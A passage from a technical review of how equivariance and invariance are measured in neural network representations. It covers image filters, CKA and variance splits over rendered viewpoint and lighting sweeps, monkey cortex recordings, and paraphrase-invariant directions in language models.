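They computed it without estimation error by using all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. They ran each image and its rotated copies through the left-to-right Sobel filter from the first section and through a Laplacian filter, which has no preferred direction. They then simplified the outputs to two values per pixel and summed them within each quadrant.

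| Rotation | Sobel filter | Laplacian filter |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.195 | 1.0 |
| 180° | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 270° | 0.195 | 1.0 |

At 180°, the Sobel output moves to the opposite side of the grid and changes sign, so a brightness rise of 4 from left to right becomes a fall of 4. The first output determines the second, so the NMI is 1.

Suppose a score assumes that the output grid turns with the picture and keeps its values. The predicted value is then 4 where the filter gives −4, an error of 8, or twice the size of the activation. The cosine similarity between prediction and output is −1, the lowest possible value. The filter is perfectly equivariant to half turns, so this error comes entirely from assuming the wrong action on the output.

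The filter really does fail to be equivariant at 90°. Suppose brightness rises from bottom to top, by 4 in one picture and by 7 in another. The filter gives 0 for both, because neither changes from left to right. After a quarter turn it gives 4 and 7, apart from sign, so no rule can predict the output after the turn from the output before it. In the experiment, the outputs before and after the turn shared 1.27 of 6.49 bits, compared with 0.20 bits for shuffled pairs. A layer containing both Sobel filters wouldn't lose this information, since a quarter turn only swaps their outputs and changes one sign.

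An equivariant layer must have a perfect NMI, because ρ(g) turns Y into Y′ and its inverse turns Y′ back into Y, so each determines the other. But a perfect score shows only that some reversible rule exists, not which one. The encrypted layer from the previous section would also get a perfect score.

A perfect score is uninformative if every image produces a different output, because one output then identifies the other under any pairing, including a random one. For unfiltered images, Schlesinger and colleagues found that shuffled pairs shared all 16 bits, just as real pairs did, so they simplified the filter outputs. Activations in a full-sized network almost never repeat exactly, so the test isn't practical there.

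### Comparing geometry with CKA

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). This method subtracts the average representation from each input's representation and computes the dot product for every pair of inputs, then does the same for the transformed inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables of dot products.

Rotating or reflecting all the representations together leaves every dot product unchanged. An equivariant layer whose hidden action is a rotation or reflection therefore has a CKA of 1. As with NMI, the reverse doesn't hold, because a high score isn't enough to identify the rule the layer follows, and a finite sample of inputs can't establish a rule for all inputs.

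CKA can also be low for an equivariant layer. Suppose edges at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° all turn by 90°. If two units have activations cos θ and sin θ, CKA is 1. If the second activation is 3 sin θ, as in the previous section, the hidden action isn't rigid, and CKA falls to 0.22. Schlesinger and colleagues assume that the actions in augmented networks are approximately rigid, and argue that departures from rigidity largely cancel in comparisons between networks of the same architecture. This assumption is significant because the maps Krey and colleagues fitted were far from rigid.

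It is still a weaker assumption than invariance. Schlesinger and colleagues tested networks on sets of points, using a version of LEE that divides the length of the derivative by the length of the representation.

| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, without augmentation | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

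Lower is better in both columns. LEE ranks the equivariant network last, with the same value the two edge units would get if they were wrongly assumed to be invariant. It ranks the untrained network first because that network hardly reacts to its input. These problems concern LEE on intermediate features and don't undermine the choice of action in the 410-model study, because the class probabilities there should stay the same.

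LEE is the better measure for aliasing. In another test, Schlesinger and colleagues took a network with a known hidden action, rotated its input by 115° and downsampled the resulting features.

| Features | Error from the known action | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
| Downsampled | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
| Blurred, then downsampled | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

Downsampling raised the error by 62 per cent, and blurring first removed most of the increase. CKA hardly changed, and was highest for the most damaged features. Interpolation changes each feature slightly but leaves the similarities between images almost intact, and CKA depends only on those similarities.

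### Augmentation and the channels

Schlesinger and colleagues compared networks trained with and without augmentation on image recognition, colouring greyscale pictures, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress. For most tasks, augmentation raised CKA in the last layer. Colouring was the exception, and the researchers suggest this may be because it relies more on texture than on position.

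Variety in the data can have a similar effect without deliberate augmentation. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), convolutional networks learned to sharpen coarse pictures of turbulent flow in a channel. Their equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew, whether or not the training included rotated copies. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall.

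Kvinge and colleagues came to a different conclusion in 2022. They rotated digits in steps of 45°, rotated each channel's grid for the original digit by the same angle, and averaged the cosine similarity between matching channels. In conventional networks trained on rotated digits, this score jumped slightly at the start of training and then hardly changed at any depth. The networks still became more invariant, so Kvinge and colleagues concluded that the invariance comes mainly from the final layers and not from equivariant layers.

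The score assumes that each channel only rotates. A layer with both Sobel filters would score poorly at 90° because the two channels swap. Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They allowed for such swaps in the networks with built-in equivariance, where the swaps are known, but not in the conventional networks, which biases the comparison against the conventional networks.

They made a preliminary check for swapped channels in AlexNet by searching for filters that are rotated copies of other filters. Conventional networks showed no sign of developing exact copies during training. But the check excluded matches between a filter and itself, so a filter that looks the same after a quarter turn would count against equivariance. It also used raw distances, with no baseline for how close an imperfect copy should be.

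Cosine similarity may be a poor choice here too. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, argue that it is unsuitable for intermediate layers and use correlation instead. For example, the activations (9, 10, 11) and (11, 10, 9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because all the values are large and positive, but their correlation is −1. Lin and colleagues say the results from the correlation measure agree with their own finding that augmentation strengthens both properties.

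Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, studied mirrored images and allowed channels to be reordered. Their networks use ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. This limits how a transformation of the input can act on hidden units. For example, it can't flip their signs, because ReLU maps both −2 and −5 to 0 but keeps 2 and 5 distinct. They show that if every layer is equivariant, the transformation can only reorder units and multiply them by positive constants.

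To find the reordering, they matched each channel with the one whose response to mirrored images was most similar to its own response to the originals. In a small convolutional network trained with mirrored copies, most first-layer filters were roughly symmetrical or had a mirrored twin. The match was closer when training also penalised different outputs for an image and its reflection. In ResNet-50, averaging a network's weights with those of its own mirrored version did less damage than averaging two separately trained networks. This suggests the pattern extends well beyond the first layer, though only for mirror images.

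### A theorem about layers

A network can be equivariant as a whole without having equivariant layers. Bökman and Kahl give a small example where the first layer uses only the first of two inputs and the second layer multiplies the result by zero. The output is always 0, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it, but no action on the hidden layer makes the first layer equivariant. Setting the first layer's weights to zero as well gives the same function with equivariant layers.

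Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that such exceptions come from degenerate weights, under three assumptions:

- The whole network is exactly equivariant.
- Its weights are identifiable: after removing inactive or redundant units, any other weights that compute the same function differ only by known symmetries of the layers, such as reordering the units. For each alternative set of weights, the symmetries that connect it to the original must be unique.
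- Changing the first layer's weights can have the same effect as transforming the input, and changing the last layer's weights can have the same effect as transforming the output. (A more general version covers networks where transformations act on every layer, including some convolutional ones.)

The proof starts by transforming the input by g and undoing the transformation at the output, which leaves the function unchanged because the network is equivariant. By the third assumption, we can write both changes as new weights in the first and last layers, so two sets of weights give the same function. Identifiability then implies that the two sets are related by a symmetry of each hidden layer, and that symmetry is the hidden action of g. Because the symmetries are unique, they combine in the same way as the transformations.

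Mathematicians have proved identifiability for plain tanh networks, where the hidden actions reorder units and change their signs. Identifiability remains an open question for deep ReLU networks and softmax attention. The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections, which pass activations around a layer. So it doesn't currently apply to AlexNet, ResNet or standard transformers. We also can't use it to predict which action a layer will have, or whether training will produce an equivariant network.

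Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce images, with a penalty for treating mirrored images differently. When they fitted a linear map after the first layer, its relative error was 0.03 with tanh and 0.40 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The GELU network's error fell to 0.11 after the second linear layer, probably because GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, which lets that layer recover a value by subtracting one unit's output from another's. Testing only after the first layer would therefore underestimate how well the GELU network preserves the symmetry.

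Transformers can also learn structure that a channel-by-channel score would miss. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer on objects made of 3D points, with 16 rotated copies of each. The attention score between points xᵢ and xⱼ has the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is a scaled dot product, which rotation doesn't change. The trained network's attention patterns stayed nearly the same when new objects were rotated. Transformations that change angles, such as shears, needed many more copies, and the network still learned them less well.

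### How much the assumed action explains

The assumed action probably explains much of the difference between Kvinge's result and the CKA measurements, because CKA ignores any reordering of units. It explains the difference from SEIS less convincingly, because SEIS also compares each channel with itself.

That difference has two other likely causes. The first is that Kvinge and colleagues followed augmented networks through training, while Lin and colleagues compared networks trained with and without augmentation. Both results are compatible with equivariance jumping early in training and then changing little, since the SEIS scores also settled early. The second is the size of the rotations. Most edge detectors respond much as before after a 15° rotation, so assuming that the channels stay in place does little harm. At 45° or 90°, a different set of detectors should respond. Scoring Kvinge's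 networks after matching their channels, alongside copies trained without rotations, would separate these explanations.

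## Sweeps of viewpoint and lighting

Turning a photographed object hides some of its surfaces and reveals others, whereas rotating the photograph rearranges pixels that are already in it. Suppose two white mugs look identical from the front, but one has a logo on the back. After both mugs are turned halfway around, only one picture shows a logo. No operation on pixels alone could produce both results, because the two starting pictures are the same.

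Moving a lamp causes the same difficulty. The brightness of a matte surface is roughly its reflectance (the share of light it reflects) times the cosine of the angle between the lamp and the direction the surface faces. A light grey patch with reflectance 0.8, tilted 60° away from the lamp, has a brightness of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A darker patch with reflectance 0.4 that faces the lamp has the same brightness. If the lamp moves by 60° to face the first patch, their brightnesses become 0.8 and 0.2.

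The two mugs produce identical activations before the turn. If the layer's activations depend on the logo at all, they differ after the turn. As with the single Sobel filter at 90°, no hidden action fits both cases, so such a layer can't be exactly equivariant to turning in depth. At best, its activations can change in a way that is right for typical objects, such as mugs with blank backs.

The experimenter therefore needs to control the scene itself, either with a turntable and a movable lamp or, more often, with a renderer, which computes images from 3D models.

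### Splitting the variance by factor

A rendered sweep usually varies several things at once, and the analysis then separates their effects:

1. Choose some objects and factors, such as viewpoint, light direction, light colour and background, and render every combination of the chosen values.
2. Record a layer's activations for each picture and subtract their overall mean.
3. For each value of a factor, average the activations over all pictures that share it. The variance of these averages is the factor's own contribution.
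4. Subtract all the factors' averages from the activations. The remainder, called the residual, depends on particular combinations of factors.

Because every combination occurs equally often, these variances add up to the total, and each can serve as a percentage share. Two invented units show how to read the shares:

| Unit | Car, front | Car, side | Chair, front | Chair, side | Object share | View share | Residual share |
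|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A turn changes unit B's activation as much as unit A's, but it lowers B's activation for the car and raises it for the chair. These changes cancel in the average over objects, so B's view share is zero. A small view share is therefore evidence of invariance only if the residual is also small.

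Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, applied this method to three convolutional networks of the time. They used 2,896 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. Each experiment paired the object's style (which chair it was, for example) with one other factor: 36 angles of rotation, 36 positions in the picture, 40 sizes, 36 lamp positions or 125 colours. For AlexNet, the shares in the last pooling layer (pool5) and the next two fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7) were:

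| Source of variance | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| Residual | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |

"Viewpoint" here is an average over separate experiments on turning, shifting and resizing, so only part of it concerns rotation in depth. The residual shrinks along with the viewpoint share, which supports the idea that later layers are less sensitive to viewpoint relative to style.

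Object colour, by contrast, accounted for 23 to 24 per cent of the variance in all three layers of AlexNet. In a network with the same architecture but trained to recognise places, its share rose from 23 to 35 per cent, and the share for background colour rose by a similar amount. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is a better clue to the type of place than to the type of object. Their main tables don't include the lamp experiment.

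Like the firing-rate score for invariance, these shares depend on the range of the sweep. The same caution applies to *MAPS*, in which Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) varied nine camera, light and background factors together. A full grid with ten values per factor would need a billion pictures per object, so they rendered 5,000 random combinations. They then used regression to predict a classifier's score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong class.

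Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest predictors in all 20 classifiers, and lighting mattered less. But camera distance varied by a factor of eight, so an object's area in the picture varied by a factor of about 64. A smaller range of distances might have changed the ranking. These results describe the networks' outputs, so they don't show which layers lose information about the camera.

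### Left and right profiles

Aubry and Russell noticed that cars facing left and right had similar representations in AlexNet's pool5, while chairs facing left and right did not. In fc6, the representation hardly distinguished left from right for either.

*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* examines this pattern. Farzmahdi and colleagues rendered 225 objects at nine angles, from left profile (−90°) to right profile (+90°). For each object and layer, they made a table of the dissimilarity between every pair of views, then flipped the table left to right and correlated it with the original. The correlation is high when a layer distinguishes between views in general but not between mirror-image ones.

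For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, this index was below 0.1 throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers and above 0.6 from fc6 onwards. Cars and boats had high values from the first layer, because their front and back halves also look roughly alike. Fruit and flowers had low values in every layer, because they look much the same from all sides and so produced little viewpoint tuning to measure.

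A unit with activation cos θ, where θ is the angle from the frontal view, has this kind of tuning. Its activation is 1 for the frontal view and 0.5 at both −60° and +60°. The unit is tuned to the size of the angle but invariant to mirroring, so its activation indicates how far a face has turned but not in which direction. A sweep from 0° to 90° would produce an ordinary tuning curve, while a test with only the two profiles would suggest invariance to viewpoint.

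Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the tuning in two steps. A picture of a symmetrical object turned to the left is the mirror image of a picture of the same object turned to the right, and both have the same label. Training on such objects therefore encourages convolutional layers in which mirroring the picture roughly mirrors each channel's grid. The next layer pools over positions, which removes the remaining left-right difference. For example, if one row of a grid is (5, 1, 0) for the left profile and (0, 1, 5) for the right, the sum is 6 either way. When they replaced fc6 with a plain average over each grid, the tuning was very similar.

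To test the first step, they trained the same small network on four datasets:

| Training images | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | Considerable |
| Digits | Very low |
| Digits, half of them mirrored, with the original labels | Considerable |
| The same images, with mirrored digits as ten extra classes | Low |

The last two rows are the most informative, because the images are identical and only the labels differ. The tuning appears when the task requires the network to ignore mirroring. None of these was a face dataset, so the network doesn't need to learn about faces to treat their two profiles alike.

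An earlier study found mirror-symmetric units in untrained networks. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed that such units exist, but many of the units that met the earlier study's criterion had lopsided curves. Under a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer of a trained network had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units as that of an untrained one. The pattern occurred in several convolutional architectures but not in a vision transformer. This fits the pooling explanation, although transformers differ from convolutional networks in many other ways.

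Monkeys have neurons like these in a face-selective area called AL. Neurons in an earlier area respond to specific views, while those in a later area respond to a face's identity largely regardless of view. Mirror-symmetric tuning may therefore be a stage on the way to invariance, though Farzmahdi and colleagues note that other models reach invariance without it.

### Rotation in depth in monkey cortex

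These face areas are part of the inferior temporal cortex, where the monkey study from the first section found little equivariance. In *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024) showed one monkey 20 rendered objects from 50 camera positions spread evenly over a sphere. They repeated each image ten times and analysed 29 neurons.

A known rotation matrix links any two positions on the sphere. For each object, Jagadeesh and colleagues searched for three weighted combinations of the neurons such that the same matrices would also link the responses. If they had found a perfect set, they could have predicted the responses to the other 49 views from the response to any one. Three combinations of 29 neurons have 87 weights, enough to fit some of the pattern by chance, so they repeated the search with the views shuffled.

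The three main patterns of variation in the neurons' responses predicted other views no better than chance. The best combinations beat their shuffled controls, but they were only about as equivariant as a late layer of AlexNet, and less equivariant than its earlier layers or the raw pixels.

Fitting each object separately made the test easier to pass, because one rule didn't have to work for all objects. But the test allowed only rigid rotations and compared noisy neurons with noise-free pixels, both of which made it harder to pass. With one monkey and 29 neurons, the result is decent evidence against a strong, simple code for rotation in this region, but weaker evidence against any code.

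Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to decode the camera position from neural networks trained on ImageNet. This worked for most networks when the decoder had been trained on the same object from other positions. For an object left out of the decoder's training, no network did better than chance.

### Viewpoint in newer models

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) found a code for viewpoint that does carry over between scenes, at least simple ones. Each scene contains a red and a blue ball on a chequered floor. As the camera moves, the renderer adjusts its aim and zoom to keep the balls' centres on the same two pixels. This removes the balls' positions in the image as a clue to the viewing direction α, leaving their apparent sizes, the shading, the shadows and the floor.

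Ding took the difference between a layer's activations at the two balls, subtracted its average over the camera's path, and fitted

change in activations ≈ W (cos α, sin α)

with one matrix W for all scenes. If the fit is good, the activations trace the same circle as the two edge units in the first section, now lying in a plane inside a much larger space. Ding also trained linear decoders to read α from a single picture, and tested them with cameras inside and outside the range used for training:

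| Source of the features | Variance explained by the plane | Error inside range | Error outside range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 (image generator) | 87% | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| PixArt-α (image generator) | 71% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| DINOv2 (trained on images alone) | 69% | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 54% | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP (trained on images and captions) | 41% | 3.0° | 7.5° |
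| Measured sizes and shadows | – | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Random guessing gives an error of 90°. The last row shows results for a small neural network given only measurements of the balls and their shadows. Inside the range, it was as accurate as any of the large models, so success there is not evidence of anything beyond a few simple cues. Outside the range it failed, while the decoders for seven of the eight models tested remained accurate to within about 8°.

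In PixArt-α, a plane fitted under one fixed light explained 62 per cent of the variance when the light differed between scenes, as much as a plane fitted to those scenes directly. But with scanned household objects, none of the models had a shared plane. Each pair of objects had its own plane, which explained about a quarter of the variance in PixArt-α. This agrees with Jagadeesh's result for objects left out of training. Ding cautions that any image cue that changes with direction in the same way in every scene would produce a shared plane, so finding one doesn't prove that the model represents an abstract angle.

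In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded nine models' features for 8,200 rendered objects turned in steps of 5°. For each view, they averaged the cosine distance between its features and those of neighbouring views, and they called the 3 per cent of views with the highest scores unstable. Many of these were "accidental" views, such as a painting seen edge-on, where a small turn reveals a whole surface. CLIP's top five guesses included the right category for 69 per cent of stable views but 3 per cent of accidental ones.

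The models agreed moderately about which views were accidental (the sets' intersection was 52 per cent of their union) but hardly at all about the other unstable views (12 per cent). This makes sense because geometry determines which views are accidental, while the others probably depend on each model's training data. Agreement on stable views was 99 per cent, but it would be about 94 per cent even if each model labelled 3 per cent of views unstable at random.

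The type of training also matters. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), the DINO models were the most stable at segmenting objects across viewpoints, and SigLIP2 did much worse. In the hardest condition of Mason and colleagues' mental rotation task, which used abstract block figures, only layers 18 and 19 of the largest DINOv3 model kept the information needed to solve it.

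### Lighting and its substitutes

There is less evidence on lighting, and some of it doesn't involve moving a light. In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, Lindsey and Issa (2024) made ten versions of 100 scenes for each of four factors. Trained networks were typically more invariant to background and lighting than an untrained network, but less invariant to object pose and camera viewpoint.

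Their "lighting" factor, however, consists of random changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the finished picture, and their "viewpoint" factor consists of crops. These changes don't move shadows or reveal hidden surfaces. They are also standard in self-supervised training, which teaches a network to give the altered copies similar representations. The result is therefore weak evidence about how networks respond to real changes in lighting.

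Lindsey and Issa's second measure, factorization, is more useful here. It is the share of the activation variance due to one factor that lies outside the main directions in which the other factors change the activations. In the vector (cos θ, sin θ, c) from the section on fitted maps, turning the object changes only the first two numbers and replacing it changes only the third, so factorization is complete even though the vector is far from invariant. Training increased factorization for all four factors, including those for which invariance fell. A layer can thus keep information about pose without mixing it with information about identity.

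Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, use ray-traced rooms under ten lighting conditions. They point out that shadows and reflections depend jointly on the light and the scene's contents. If the variance in activations were split by factor, much of the effect of shadows and reflections would therefore end up in the residual, and the share assigned to lighting would understate how much a lamp changes the activations.

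*PI-Light* (2026) compared DINOv2's last-layer features under real changes of lighting. Cosine similarity was 0.97 to 0.98 between images of the same scene under different lighting, and 0.90 when the lighting stayed the same but the image quality was lower. In this comparison, lighting affected the features less than the loss of quality did. The result doesn't establish how invariant the layer is, because it covers only a few images and has no baseline of unrelated scenes.

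### Controls for renders, lamps and video

To check whether their results from renders also apply to photographs, Aubry and Russell repeated the analysis on photographs of 80 objects from 41 viewpoints each. From pool5 to fc7, the share for rotation fell from 35.4 to 29.5 per cent and the share for style rose from 21.6 to 30.5 per cent. These changes were in the same direction as in the renders, but smaller. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that equivariance to mirroring increased through AlexNet's convolutional layers as clearly for ordinary photographs as for renders.

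Turning an object also changes its size in the picture, its average brightness and its contrast, any of which could produce a tuning curve. Farzmahdi and colleagues equalised the brightness and contrast of the object's pixels across views. Equalising them would be a poor control in a lighting sweep, where brightness is part of what the lamp changes. Ding's decoder based on sizes and shadows is an alternative that measures how much such cues can explain. Ding's design still had a confound, because every camera outside the training range also had an unfamiliar elevation for its viewing direction. Varying elevation and direction independently would separate their effects.

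A change of light can also alter an object's apparent colour or material. A white wall under an orange lamp may have the same pixel values as an orange wall under a white one. People usually still see the first wall as white, an ability that *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls colour constancy. They are less reliable with materials. Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026), in *AppCon-Bench*, asked people and 12 vision-language models which of two rendered objects had the same material as a third. The percentages of correct answers were:

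| What differed from the reference | People | Qwen3.8-27B (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 77% | 80% |
| Shape | 83% | 74% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. These results are answers rather than activations, but they reveal a problem for sweeps, because a unit that changes when the lamp moves might respond to the light itself or to how shiny the surface appears. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can vary material and lighting independently in one grid and check whether changing the material under a fixed light has the same effect on the unit.

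Video adds realism but mixes transformations, as in the rotation videos that Goodfellow and colleagues made by turning a camera by hand. Michalkiewicz and colleagues used videos that people filmed while walking around objects. Some of the unstable views were blurred, upside down or partly blocked, so a jump in the features didn't always come from the change of angle. A motorised turntable with a fixed camera and lamp removes most of these extra changes. Where only natural video is available, comparing several kinds of footage helps. Lindsey and Issa's main findings about factorization held both for films in which mainly the camera moved and for films in which mainly the objects did.

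## Sweeps of wording

Rewording a sentence is harder to sweep than turning an object or moving a lamp, because rewording has no natural scale. Turning a mug by 20° is twice as large a change as turning it by 10°, but there is no comparable way to measure the change from "We must carefully observe the rules" to "The rules must be followed with care", a pair that Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) use in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. Counting the changed words doesn't provide a scale, since "The bridge is not open" and "The bridge is now open" differ by one word and mean opposite things. Most text studies therefore compare each original with a few variants and plot similarity against depth in the network instead of the amount of change.

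Paraphrases also have no inverse (see the first section), and they may change the meaning. For example, the second sentence about the rules no longer specifies who has to follow them.

Rewording usually changes the number of tokens as well. A rotated photograph fills the same grid as the original, so an experimenter can compare the two position by position. The first sentence about the rules has six words and the second has seven, in a different order, so their positions don't match. The experimenter first has to reduce each sentence to a single vector, and how they do this affects the curve.

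### Last token or average

In most current language models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. But the two versions in the example end in different words, "rules" and "care", which makes their last vectors differ in ways that have little to do with meaning. If both sentences end with a full stop, that shared token makes the vectors more similar for a reason unrelated to meaning. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) drops the last two tokens of every sentence for this reason.

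Averaging the token vectors uses the whole sentence but discards word order. At the input layer, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. Joining the vectors end to end keeps the order, but it requires the same number of tokens from every sentence.

The 2025 study compared all three methods on English sentences from novels and their Italian translations, using DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. For each English sentence, it found the nearest other English sentence, then ranked how close the translations of the two were. Its measure, the information imbalance, is twice the average rank divided by the number of sentences. With 1,000 sentences, an average rank of 5 gives 0.01. Unrelated representations give about 1, and shuffling the translations gave 1 at every layer.

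With all three methods, the imbalance was lowest in the central layers, so the representations of translations are most alike there. Averaging gave the lowest values, and the last token alone did worse than several tokens together, which suggests that information about meaning is spread over many tokens. The curves for Spanish, Dutch, German and French were close to the Italian one, while the Hungarian curve had the same shape but higher values.

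Acevedo, Laio and Baroni used a similar score on about 2,000 short English sentences, reversed so that 0 means no relation and 1 means that the nearest neighbours agree perfectly. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and averaging the token vectors raised their scores compared with joining them. Pairs with the same grammar but unrelated meanings scored above 0.7 at every layer with joined vectors, and lower, but still above 0.4, with averaged ones. Averaging therefore makes a layer look more invariant to wording and less organised by grammar than joining does.

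### Similarity that doesn't come from meaning

One of the same-grammar pairs is "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Random pairs score 0, but same-grammar pairs score above 0.7 because the score compares neighbourhoods. If a layer groups sentences by grammar, the neighbours of the traveller sentence will be the partners of the fox sentence's neighbours. Shared grammar could also account for part of the similarity between paraphrases.

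To separate meaning from grammar, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of each sentence's translations into six languages, which should cancel most of the grammar and leave the meaning. They then removed the component along this average from the sentence's own vector. Similarity between paraphrases fell sharply in the central layers, and fell less when they removed the average of an unrelated sentence. In a retrieval test, the right paraphrase was among the three closest candidates 85 per cent of the time. This dropped to 66 per cent when they removed the sentence's own meaning average, and to 83 per cent when they removed an unrelated one. Removing the average of sentences with the same grammar raised it to 90 per cent, so shared grammar had made the right paraphrase harder to find in this test.

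Shared words cause a similar problem. If paraphrases have more words in common than the random sentences in the baseline, a layer that only registers vocabulary will appear to register meaning. The control is a sentence with a different meaning but the same word overlap as the paraphrase. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) has a dataset that contains even stricter pairs. "What is the official language of France?" shares six of its seven words with "What is the official flower of France?", but only three with its paraphrase "Which language is officially recognized in France?" If a layer places the paraphrase closer to the original than the flower question, word overlap can't be the reason.

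Raw cosine similarity can also be high for unrelated sentences, because the activation vectors of language models tend to share a large common component. The experimenter removes this component by subtracting each layer's average activation vector over many sentences. Scores based on distance ranks don't need this step, since adding the same vector to every representation leaves the distances unchanged.

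Language models now write most of the paraphrases, and some unintentionally change the meaning. For the prompt "Describe the cognitive benefits of regular meditation practice", the same dataset lists "Explain the mental effects of consistent meditation practice" as preserving the meaning and "Describe the psychological benefits of regular meditation practice" as changing it. Many readers would probably swap these labels. Labels like these make a network look less invariant than it is, so people should check a sample, preferably without seeing the labels.

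### Directions that follow meaning

A similarity score covers all of a layer's activations at once. Dasgupta and colleagues look instead for particular directions in activation space that respond to meaning and not to wording. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a prompt, and write some variants that preserve its meaning and others that change it.
2. Record the last token's vector at one layer for each sentence, and subtract the original prompt's vector from each variant's. This gives one change, Δz, per variant.
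3. Average the products ΔzΔzᵀ over each set. Call the resulting matrix S_sp for the meaning-preserving variants and S_sc for the meaning-changing ones. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀSv is the average squared change along v.
4. Solve S_sc v = λ S_sp v. Each solution is a direction v with a number λ, which is the squared change along v under new meanings divided by the squared change under new wordings.

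Like the baselines in the section on invariance, the ratio prevents a direction from scoring well just because it hardly reacts to anything.

Suppose a layer has two units. Two paraphrases change the activations by (1, 4) and (1, −4), and two changes of meaning change them by (3, 5) and (3, −5). The off-diagonal entries of both matrices cancel, so the solutions are the two units themselves:

| Direction | Squared change, new meaning | Squared change, new wording | Difference | Ratio λ |
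|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Unit 2 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 1.56 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation, so it would rank unit 2 first, because changes of meaning move that unit most. Contrastive PCA subtracts one matrix from the other. With equal weights, it would also rank unit 2 first, with a difference of 9 against 8 for unit 1. The ratio ranks unit 1 first, which is the better choice here because a paraphrase moves unit 2 almost as far as a new meaning does.

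The dataset has 1,400 prompts from 13 domains. Each prompt comes with 20 paraphrases, 10 variants that change a detail, and 10 that change the topic. Dasgupta and colleagues used half of each kind to find the directions and the other half to test them. They studied nine chat models with 4 to 16 billion parameters and kept the 32 directions with the largest λ for each prompt and layer.

In their example from a Llama model, the leading values of λ generally grew with depth, and they report that the separation was clearest in the middle to late layers. They also measured the squared distance between two prompts' groups of sentences, and in the nine models only 1 to 2 per cent of it lay outside the 32 directions. However, this test doesn't penalise a set of directions for also containing variation in wording, so the whole activation space would get a perfect 0.

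The interventions are more informative. Dasgupta and colleagues took the last token's activations for a prompt and replaced their component in the 32 directions with that of another sentence, the donor. They ran the remaining layers and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities for the next token. Then they kept the original component in the 32 directions and replaced everything else. The table gives the range over the nine models.

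| Donor | Replacing the 32 directions | Replacing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.03–0.05 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Variant with a changed meaning | 0.34–0.43 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Sentence from another prompt's group | 0.97–0.99 | 0.01–0.11 |

Within the 32 directions, a changed meaning has eight to ten times the effect of a paraphrase. Outside those directions, replacements from meaning-changing donors have slightly less effect than those from paraphrases, so the difference isn't just because the meaning-changing donors are further away in general. These results use variants that played no part in finding the directions. Separate figures for the variants that change only a detail would be a stricter test, because changes of topic are easy to detect.

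The right-hand column fits the theory less well. Paraphrases and changed meanings have similar effects, as one might expect if the rest held only wording. But replacing the rest with a paraphrase's has about three times the effect of replacing the 32 directions, so the rest clearly matters to the output. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that it probably retains some meaning. They also tested donors from unrelated groups, on three groups, and oddly these disturbed the output less than a paraphrase does.

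The effect of depth is uncertain too. The paper describes the effect of a changed meaning as growing with depth in all nine models, but its figures for layers 3, 5 and 8 don't all follow this pattern. The effect of replacing the chosen directions grew across these layers in Llama-3-8B (0.010, 0.040 and 0.109) but shrank in InternLM2-7B (0.164, 0.106 and 0.037).

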